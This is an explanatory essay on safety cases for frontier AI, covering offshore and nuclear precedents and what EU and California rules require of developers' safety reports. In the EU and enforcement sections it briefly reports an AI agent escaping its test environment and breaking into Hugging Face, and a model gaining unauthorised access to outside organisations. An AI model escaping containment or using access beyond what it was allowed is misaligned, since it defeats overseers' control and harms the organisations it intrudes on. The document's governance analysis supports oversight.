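# Safety cases for frontier AI: what regulators expect and why readers cannot verify prose documents

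## What a safety case is and where the practice comes from

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The company that builds or runs the system writes it, usually before a major decision such as starting up a plant or releasing a product. Someone else, often a regulator, reviews it before the decision. Operators of nuclear power stations, oil platforms and railways have used safety cases for decades, especially in Britain. Since 2024, researchers, governments and some developers have taken up the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

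The usual definition of a safety case comes from Britain's Ministry of Defence, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes it in full. It requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe. Because the case must be comprehensible, a document that its reader cannot follow does not meet the definition, even if the system is safe.

### The parts of a case

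*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope defines what the case covers. For an oil platform, this would be the platform itself, its location, its equipment and the maximum number of people on board. The objective is the top claim, which the whole case has to establish. For the platform, it might be that the operator has reduced the risk of death from fire, explosion or collapse as far as is reasonably practicable.

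The argument breaks the top claim into smaller claims that together imply it. These are that the operator has found every hazard that could cause a major accident, has measures in place against each one, and has a management system that keeps those measures working. Each of these claims is then broken down further. For a gas leak, for instance, sensors must detect the gas, valves must cut off the supply, and the crew must have a refuge that stays habitable until they can leave. The process stops at leaf claims, which rest directly on evidence. For example, a furnace test of the wall panels could support the leaf claim that the refuge walls hold back a fire for an hour.

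A reviewer of a safety case first checks whether the smaller claims, if true, imply the larger one. If the list of hazards leaves out a helicopter crash, the top claim does not follow, even if every line in the document is true. The reviewer also checks whether the evidence supports the lowest-level claims. A furnace test on a new panel, for example, is weak evidence about a panel that has corroded for twenty years. Buhl and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer throughout, so the reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise. They also want the top claim to be about outcomes, because "we followed the design standard" and "we ran the best available tests" can both be true of an unsafe system.

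The UK Government's *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* require the operator of a platform in British waters to send its safety case to the authorities, normally at least six months before starting up. The platform may not start operating until they accept the case. The operator must review the case thoroughly at least every five years. A material change, such as moving the platform to a new location, requires a revised case and a new acceptance. The authorities can also order revisions. If they do not accept the revised case, they can suspend the case, and the platform may not operate during the suspension.

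### Two ways to draw the argument

Safety cases can grow long, so engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, each claim is a "goal" in a rectangle. A parallelogram below it holds the "strategy", which explains how the writer has divided the goal, for example "argue over each hazard in turn". Arrows lead down to smaller goals and then to circles, which stand for evidence. Other symbols record context and assumptions. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) use GSN for AI in *Safety Cases*. Their top goal is that a set of AI systems will not cause a catastrophe, and they divide it into particular outcomes that the developer must rule out. They add that a writer can attach a probability to each box and combine the numbers into an overall estimate of risk.

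Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) comes from the British consultancy Adelard and is named after its three kinds of element. As Buhl and colleagues point out, GSN's users apply the word "argument" to the whole hierarchy of claims, while in CAE it means the justification that links a particular claim to what supports it. This justification is easy to skip. Feakins and colleagues found a published AI template that puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. A model's failure at a set of hacking tests bears on that claim only if the tests resemble what real attackers would try, and the writer would have to explain in the argument why they do.

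### What a safety case adds to other documents

AI developers already publish safety frameworks, which overlap with safety cases. A safety framework is a company's standing policy for assessing and limiting severe risks across all its models. For example, it might require extra safeguards for any model above a certain level of hacking ability. A safety case concerns one system. It must show that the developer followed its own policy and, according to Buhl and colleagues, must also justify that policy by explaining why a model below the threshold is safe enough to release in the way the company intends.

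A system card is the report a company publishes alongside a new model, describing its training, abilities and test results. Many system cards imply an argument (the model failed the dangerous tasks, therefore it is safe to release) without setting out the steps, so a reader has to reconstruct the reasoning before checking it. A test report is narrower still, recording only what testers did and what happened. In a safety case, it would appear as evidence under one or more leaf claims.

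A safety case is harder to distinguish from a risk assessment, because it builds on one. In a risk assessment, analysts identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and decide on controls. Feakins and colleagues treat this work as the foundation of any safety case. Without it, in their view, the document becomes a "paper safety" exercise that merely approves a decision already made. The safety case adds an argument, based on the assessment, that the analysts missed nothing important and that the remaining risk is acceptable.

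### Goals instead of rules

Safety cases are part of goal-setting regulation, in which the state sets the required result, such as keeping risks as low as reasonably practicable, and each operator chooses how to achieve it. The operator uses the safety case to show that its chosen methods achieve that result. Under prescriptive regulation, the state decides which precautions an industry must take, and inspectors check that companies have taken them. A 1989 British regulation on emergency valves for offshore pipelines worked this way. In *Regulatory reform*, the consultancy Risktec traces the goal-setting principle to Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 and sums it up as "those that create risk are best placed to manage it".

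The practice is older than that Act. Feakins and colleagues date its formal start to the British nuclear industry in 1965, the year of the Nuclear Installations Act, which forbade anyone, with certain exceptions, to install or operate a reactor without a site licence. The licence conditions now contain the explicit duty to write a safety case. Guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) cites one condition that requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and another that requires periodic review.

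Safety cases came to the oil industry after an explosion on 6 July 1988 on Piper Alpha, a North Sea production platform run by Occidental. The explosion started fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen reported on 12 November 1990, and the energy secretary, John Wakeham, summarised its findings in Parliament that day (Hansard, 1990). Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found faults, and the authorities had successfully prosecuted Occidental over some of them. But Cullen concluded that the system did not sufficiently cover how the company managed safety as a whole. His main recommendation, out of 106, was that every operator should submit a safety case for each installation, covering its management system, its control of major hazards, and refuge and escape for the crew. He thought new regulations should mostly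 "set goals to be achieved rather than prescribe specific measures", although he expected some detailed rules to remain.

The rules themselves may not have been at fault. In the same debate, Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition, said there were eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, and cited Cullen's finding that persistent understaffing had made inspections less frequent and less thorough. Wakeham replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980. If Dobson was right, part of the problem was that the regulator had too few inspectors. Changing from rules to safety cases does not fix that, and reviewing an argument probably takes more skill than checking valves against a list.

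The government accepted the report and made the *Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* on 16 November of that year. They came into force on 31 May 1993, and from 30 November 1995 no installation could lawfully operate without an accepted safety case. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, reviewed their effects in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). It put the industry's costs to the end of 1995 at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion and reported evidence of a substantial fall in risk. However, the risk figures came from calculations in a limited number of the safety cases, so they are weak evidence that the cases made platforms safer. Researchers also surveyed 21 companies. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management, and ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence.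 Managers broadly liked the idea of a safety case, but many complained about the paperwork.

*New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*, in Oil & Gas Journal, describes an early exercise with exemplar safety cases. Many of them did not show how the hazards, the risk assessment and the planned improvements connected, partly because different people, including consultants, had written different sections. Similar problems appeared later. Haddon-Cave (2017), who had led the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, recalled that outsourcing the aircraft's safety case had produced "a large amount of paper". Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

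### The 2024 proposals for AI

Clymer and colleagues applied the method to catastrophic AI risk in March 2024. In their version, a developer defines everything it plans to deploy (models, other software and human staff), lists the outcomes it must rule out, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then splits this system into subsystems and assesses what harm each could do alone, then what harm they could do by interacting.

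In the most influential part of their paper, Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments for safety into four kinds, which they illustrate with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security firm vouches for its safety (deference). For AI, deference means relying on the assessment of another AI system already judged trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to use these arguments in that order as models grew more capable.

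Even an inability argument, the simplest kind, needs several steps. A "red team" of experts playing the attacker lists ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Because testing these directly would be dangerous, the team devises harmless proxy tasks that anyone following such a plan would have to master. The developer then shows that the model fails the tasks even after extra training on them. It must also argue that this training would have brought out the ability if the model had it, that the model will not acquire it after release, and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers. The last claim is especially hard to support, since a red team cannot test a strategy that none of its members has thought of.

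For regulators, Clymer and colleagues had five recommendations. Regulators should:

- tolerate lower probabilities for worse outcomes;
- commission a "risk case" from outside experts, who argue that the system is dangerous, and weigh it against the developer's safety case as a court would;
- have auditors keep watch after release, and revoke approval if new evidence undermines the case;
- publish guidelines on how they will judge cases;
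- turn those guidelines into hard standards where they can.

Later in 2024, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, examined more closely whether regulators should use safety cases. A government could require developers to submit cases purely as information, with no power to block a release, or it could use the cases to judge whether a developer had met a legal duty to manage risk. They thought the method suited the AI industry because nobody could yet write adequate rules, developers knew far more than regulators, and the few companies at the frontier could afford the work. They also saw drawbacks. Cases may be long, technical and partly secret, so the public cannot easily tell whether the regulator is reviewing them properly, and some inadequate cases will pass because review depends on judgement. They advised governments, for now, to encourage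 companies to write and share cases, to fund research and outside reviewers, and to consider giving cases a formal role in compliance. They added that regulators might want to wait until they could tell developers what an adequate case looks like.

The papers' examples of a top claim show how open that last matter was. Clymer and colleagues suggest a probability of catastrophe below 0.1% over the deployment period, where a catastrophe might mean thousands of deaths. Buhl and colleagues sketch a limit of one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Both figures are only illustrations, but for a one-year deployment they differ by a factor of ten thousand.

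Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older engineering tradition, object that the AI work concentrates on testing a finished model, whereas an aircraft engine's safety comes from decisions made from the first design onward. This objection has some force against Clymer and colleagues, who say they focus on deployment decisions, but less against Buhl and colleagues, who want developers to sketch the case while planning a training run and keep it up to date after release. Feakins and colleagues also think that hard standards defeat the purpose of a goal-setting regime, though Cullen expected some to remain in offshore regulation. They note that authorities including the Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases. Risk cases were proposed because a reviewer who sees only the developer's argument may not notice what it leaves out, and that problem remains.

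That difficulty grows when the developer submits a prose case, which is ordinary text that does not mark the steps of the argument. Anyone who has to write or judge such a document for an AI model needs to know what regulators ask for, since laws and codes mostly use other names for it. They also need to know whether a reader can verify the document by checking independently that the premises are true and that the conclusion follows from them.

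## What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of frontier models to assess and reduce the severe risks from their models. A voluntary code implements this duty through two documents, a safety framework for the whole company and a model report for each model. Developers must use the model report to justify releasing the model, so it serves much of the purpose of a safety case.

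### From Article 55 to the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risk is roughly the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society from the abilities of the most advanced models. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, put the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, about the scale of GPT-4. Campos runs SaferAI, an organisation that advises governments and companies on risk management.

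Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarizes the four duties in Article 55(1). The developer must evaluate the model to identify systemic risks, assess and mitigate those risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure against digital and physical intrusion. The duty to argue that the model is safe comes instead from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which outside experts drafted over ten months with developers taking part.

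Signing the Code is optional. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer may show in another way that it complies with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta had not signed when Campos spoke in August 2025. The Code expressly states that following it, even closely, is not conclusive proof of compliance.

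Like Britain's offshore regulations, the Code mostly sets goals and leaves the means to the developer. For example, safety measures must withstand attempts to defeat them, and the chapter lists possible measures, such as filtering training data or releasing the model in stages, but requires none of them. It is more prescriptive about protecting the model from theft, even specifying the strength of the encryption. A developer that departs from the listed security measures must achieve the same objectives by other means.

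### What goes into a model report

The developer must describe the model's architecture, abilities and tendencies, how it trained the model, and the uses it expects, including any use in building or testing other models. It must also list the versions it will release and supply a specification of the intended behaviour: the principles the model should follow, their order of priority, the topics on which it should refuse requests, and the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a user's first message).

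The developer must also give a "detailed justification" of why the systemic risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, a company that relies on its model being unable to plan a long cyberattack might list the appearance of a tool that does the planning for the model. The developer must also describe how it reached its decision to proceed and whether anyone outside the company influenced that decision.

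The risk analysis behind this justification must cover at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The developer must also look for other risks. For each risk, it develops scenarios, estimates how likely and severe the harm is, and compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have elicited the model's full capabilities. Campos considered the scenarios an important advance because companies had rarely published even a ten-line description of the events they were guarding against, and without one nobody could judge whether their thresholds made sense.

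The developer includes in the report all evaluation results that bear on the risks and explains how the testers ran and scored each evaluation. It adds at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the reader can interpret the results independently. Five random samples have about a 95% chance of missing a fault that shows up in one run out of a hundred. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can ask for more samples.

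For each safety measure, the developer explains how it meets the Code's standard and where it falls short. As an example of a limitation, Samwald and colleagues say that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to detect. The report also covers security against theft, and plans for developing the model over the next six months.

Outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is similar to a model already treated as safe, or the developer searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time, and attach their reports as far as confidentiality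 permits. The Code's requirements don't show how much access outsiders get in practice, or how far that access falls short of what a check needs (the audit gap).

The deadlines are looser than those for an oil platform, which needs an accepted safety case before it starts up. A developer need only give the AI Office its model report by the time the model goes on the market, and the Code contains no step at which the Office accepts or rejects the report. If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version includes the reasons for proceeding and any information that changes the general picture of risk, but it need not include the evaluation results. The Office may therefore have the developer's conclusion and reasons, but not the evidence for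 them, for three weeks after a release.

Afterwards, the developer must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the justification. Serious incidents, near misses, new tools or better testing methods can be such grounds. If the developer changes the model enough to require an update, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a stronger model will replace them within a month, or they count as similar to a safe model. The developer must send each updated report within five business days of approving it.

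### Deciding that a risk is acceptable

The developer sets its own standard of acceptable risk in its safety framework. For each of the four named risks, it defines measurable tiers of model capability, at least one of which must be higher than the model has reached. The developer must describe the safeguards required at each tier and justify why using the tiers this way keeps the risk acceptable. Buhl and colleagues wanted this defence of company policy in the safety case, but it appears in the framework rather than the model report, so a reader needs both documents to follow the whole argument.

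When the developer compares a model with its tiers, it must add a safety margin. The margin must account for abilities that improve after testing, tests that fail to bring out what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose a company sets its cyberattack tier at breaking into 50% of a set of simulated company networks, and its new model breaks into 30%. If the company thinks better tools and more thorough testing could raise that figure by 15 percentage points, the model stays below the tier. If it thinks the increase could be 25 points, it should treat the model as having reached the tier and put the stronger safeguards in place before release.

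Samwald and colleagues say the margin must be appropriate to the risk, but they give no figure for it and no method for calculating it. They also set no common limit on the risk. An estimate may be a probability, a range, or a word such as "moderate". As an example of a rough estimate, Campos imagined a company putting the odds that someone misuses its model to kill more than a thousand people at between 1% and 10%. Even 1% is ten times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues suggested as a ceiling for catastrophe, and the Code has no rule for deciding which company standards are too lax. It does require a developer to act on its own judgement. The developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

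A shorter route exists for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison is made one risk at a time, and the new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on light, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from small increases that add no material risk.
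- No known difference between the two, in design, abilities or safeguards for example, could reasonably be expected to raise the risk materially.

Campos gave the example of a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. Once the company has shown that the large model is safe and applied similar safeguards to the other two, it has little left to do for them. It must still justify the comparison to the AI Office, but it can skip outside evaluation, the six-monthly updates and the public summary for the smaller models.

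This is sensible when the models really are closely related, but the reference model is the weak point. A model can qualify as a reference if it has been through the full assessment, its developer found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received the report, though the Office need not have agreed with it. A model can also qualify if it was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, in which case it may never have had an assessment of the kind the Code now demands. Either way, the developer must know the model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. An error about the reference model carries over to every model that relies on it. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the parts of the assessment it skipped.

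### How the model report compares with a safety case

The chapter contains most of the parts of a safety case, though it never uses the term. These include some provision for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument.

| Part of a safety case | What the Code requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Description of the model, its versions and expected uses | Little |
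| Top claim | That the systemic risks are acceptable | A common limit on risk |
| Argument | A "detailed justification" | Any duty to divide the claim into smaller ones and show how they connect |
| Evidence | Evaluation results, random samples, outside reports | Any duty to tie each result to the claim it supports |
| Defeaters | Conditions that would end the justification; uncertainties; limits of safeguards | Any duty to list objections to the argument and answer them |
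| Review | Delivery to the AI Office | Acceptance before release |
| Upkeep | Updates after material changes, and every six months for top models | Little |

The Code is demanding about evidence and upkeep, and its six-monthly updates are far more frequent than the five-yearly reviews of offshore safety cases. It requires much less of the argument. A developer could cover every item on the list with two pages of justification and two hundred pages of test results, leaving the reader to work out which result supports which statement and whether the statements add up to the conclusion. The AI template that Feakins and colleagues criticised had the same fault, and the Code does little to prevent it. The Code also allows a careful developer to present the same items in a full safety case with a diagram of the argument.

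The chapter specifies what the report must contain but not how it should be laid out. By contrast, the Code's Transparency chapter, which covers basic documentation for all general-purpose models, comes with an official form that developers can fill in, according to the European Commission's page on the Code. For the safety documents, developers can work from an unofficial example, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, wrote it from the perspective of an imaginary developer. The example draws mainly on the Code and includes a section on what a model report contains.

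### Who reads the report and what the AI Office can do

The AI Office receives the full model report, except for anything that national security law forbids the developer to share. It has support from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a Lead Scientific Adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The developer must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. Campos doubted that the summaries would include estimates of risk, which companies were keeping to themselves for fear of bad publicity.

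Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to enforce the Act. It can demand documents and information (Article 91), run its own evaluations of a model (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93). The evaluations can extend to the source code, according to Lawfare. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Office's strong powers to intervene after a release partly make up for the lack of an acceptance step before it, but the Office has to notice a problem first.

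The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described some of the subjects to Euractiv that week. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that does not answer can expect a second request, then a fine if it still does not reply.

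Virkkunen did not name the recipients of the safety questions. In October Euronews identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic and connected the requests to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the story, the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The requests Euronews described may be the same ones made in August, since Virkkunen listed much the same subjects in October.

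Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers models that escape during testing. The Code is meant to apply throughout a model's life, including development, but the model report is due only when the model goes on the market, so a laboratory accident can happen before the regulator has any argument to read. The regulator may not receive an incident report either, because the duty to file one depends on how one reads a single definition, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Incidents are among the grounds for updating a model report, so a narrow reading of the definition could also leave the Office unable to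 tell that a report is out of date.

### Martino Lena's objection

The subjects that Virkkunen named are all company practices, and do not include the reasoning by which a developer concludes that a risk is acceptable. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office is badly placed to see that reasoning. Deciding what "safe" means, which test result is conclusive, and when to stop testing involves value judgements as well as technical findings. Because the Code lets developers decide what is relevant and how to describe it, they can present these judgements as matters of method or leave them out of a report. Readers cannot contest these judgements if they do not recognise them as choices.

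Martino Lena gives three examples from the autumn of 2026. First, OpenAI had trained its model GPT-6 Astra to refuse dangerous requests, which made tests of its dangerous abilities hard to interpret, because a refusal might hide either an ability or the lack of one. OpenAI scored refusals as if the model had completed the task, choosing to risk overstating the danger. Second, OpenAI released Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, arguing that the model's good values were the main safeguard. Third, Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute no access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Martino Lena accepts that all these decisions may be defensible, but she objects that regulators are relying on the companies' good faith.

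As a remedy, she proposes that the AI Office publish and maintain a taxonomy of the points in a model's life at which developers must make such judgements. It could follow the Code's existing stages, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Each developer would record its decision at each point and the principles behind it. The Office could then compare companies, see which regularly differ from the rest, and ask why, but it would not prescribe the answers.

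The Code already covers more of these choices than Martino Lena's argument suggests. Developers must explain in a model report how they scored their evaluations, which should include how they treated refusals. They must also record their "key decisions" on risk and their reasons for relying on a particular practice, and show these records to the Office on request. Martino Lena acknowledges that parts of the Code require justification. She can still fairly say that the Office has to know what to ask for, and that answers are hard to compare when each company uses its own format.

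Whoever writes a fixed list would have to foresee where the important choices arise, even though testing methods change from one model to the next. A developer could fill in every entry and still leave a new, more important choice unrecorded. It is also hard to separate value judgements from choices of method. Counting refusals as successes is both a judgement about which error is worse and ordinary caution in measurement, so two companies might classify it differently. And a record of choices would not show how much depends on each one. Counting refusals the other way matters a great deal if it would move Astra to a lower risk tier with weaker safeguards, but hardly matters if Astra would stay in the same tier. To find out which is true, the Office would have to trace the argument from the test score to the claim that the risk is acceptable.

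## What US states require and what Congress is considering

Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI safety, so the statutory duty to publish safety documents comes from the states. California acted first with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. The law relies on publicity and on penalties for misleading the public. No official has to judge whether the argument for a model's safety is good enough, and lawmakers in Sacramento and Washington have since been working out who should do so.

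### Who and what SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and his office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented it as a way to build public trust while still encouraging innovation. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations of computing power, ten times the European threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company that takes a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

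Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller frontier developer need only publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, and very little of this concerns safety.

The law covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or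 to a crime such as murder or theft.

SB 53's threshold of fifty casualties is far lower than the thousand deaths in Buhl and colleagues' example. But the law specifies only how severe the harm must be, not how probable it must be before the risk counts as material. Two companies could therefore assess the same model, agree on every test result, and still disagree about whether it poses a catastrophic risk.

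### What a large developer has to write

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must then comply with the framework.

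A developer must publish the transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. In the report, a large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It may put this information in a system card, which companies were already publishing before the law.

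Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. State officials may therefore learn about a model while only the company's own staff are using it, before any EU model report is due. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

| Document | Reader | Deadline | What the developer must explain |
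|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | The public | Review at least yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | Its methods, and its reasons for any material change |
| Transparency report | The public | By the model's release | Summaries of assessments and results |
| Internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | A summary of any assessment |
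| Incident report | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | What happened, and why it counts as a critical incident |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 requires a developer to give reasons for changing its framework, for blacking out part of a document, and for classing an incident as critical. It does not require the developer to state or give reasons for the most important judgement, that a model is safe enough to release. A transparency report could say that the company tested the model for help with biological weapons, that the model stayed below the company's threshold, and that an outside group ran some of the tests. Such a report would arguably summarise everything the law lists, but the reader would still not know how close the model came to the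 threshold, how hard the testers tried, or why the company put the threshold where it did.

California's SB 53 requires two elements of a safety case, a scope and a summary of the evidence, but not a top claim or an argument. The EU's Code calls for a top claim and an argument, and it bars developers from proceeding when they find the risks unacceptable. SB 53 has no such bar, so it would allow a company to release a model despite a bad result if the company's own framework did.

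Because the company must obey its own framework, it also has a reason to keep the framework vague. A promise to "consider appropriate mitigations" is hard to break and hard to enforce, unlike a promise to delay any model that completes more than half of a given set of hacking tasks. However, a company that replaces the specific promise with the vague one must publish the change and its reasons within a month, so critics and journalists can see that it has weakened its commitment.

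### How a false statement would come to light

The strongest protection for readers of these documents is that a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. Honest mistakes are exempt if the developer had reasonable grounds for what it wrote.

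A company might report that its model cannot help an attacker plan a large cyberattack. If it relied on weak tests that it reasonably believed were good enough, the statement may be wrong but is lawful. If it left out a stronger test that showed the model could help, the statement is probably misleading. Nobody outside the company could tell these two cases apart by reading the report. SB 53 also lets developers redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years, but the law does not require them to send that text to the state.

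Employees are the most likely source of a correction. The law protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public, to the state Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update their officers and directors on its contents every quarter.

Incident reports are a weaker check because the definition of a critical incident is narrow. Theft of a model and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agent in the summer of 2026 would probably not have qualified on its own.

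Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The European maximum is 3% of turnover, which would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that breaks the ban on misleading statements faces no fine under the law itself.

### Outside checking, from SB 1047 to the laws of 2026

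SB 1047, which the California legislature passed a year before SB 53, did provide for outside checks. It would have required developers to assess a model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place before releasing it, with third-party auditors checking their compliance. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models and banned the release or use of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted policy to rest on better evidence.

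SB 53 keeps little of the audit requirement. A developer must describe its approach to using third parties and summarise how far they were involved with each model. A developer that used no third parties could apparently comply by saying so.

Newsom signed two bills on the subject on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. The first, SB 813, creates a state designation for auditors called "independent verification organisations". The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical skill, and is free from control by the company it assesses. That company may pay the auditor market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the findings.

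SB 813 does not require developers to hire one of these organisations, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme voluntary. Developers have an incentive to take part because, if someone sues them over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. The auditor sends the state an annual report on its methods, funding and governance, but the report need not include its findings at any company.

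Independence is hard to define in this field because outside investigators often depend on the developer for the resources they need. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and ran the analysis on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Under SB 813, the agency will have to decide whether an auditor that accepts such help is still independent.

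The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors themselves. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or carry out an audit of the controls that a company needs to comply with state AI law without first joining a public register. An audit of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would presumably fall under this rule. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must give the company a signed report that covers:

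- the scope and results of the audit, with the documents needed to show the basis for those results;
- whether the company has followed its own safety standards, as far as the audit covers them;
- measures that would fix each deficiency, where appropriate;
- the limits of the audit, including any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access" available to the auditor.

The last item would be very useful to anyone judging a developer's claims, because it would record the audit gap in writing. But the company is the only party the auditor must give this report to, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it.

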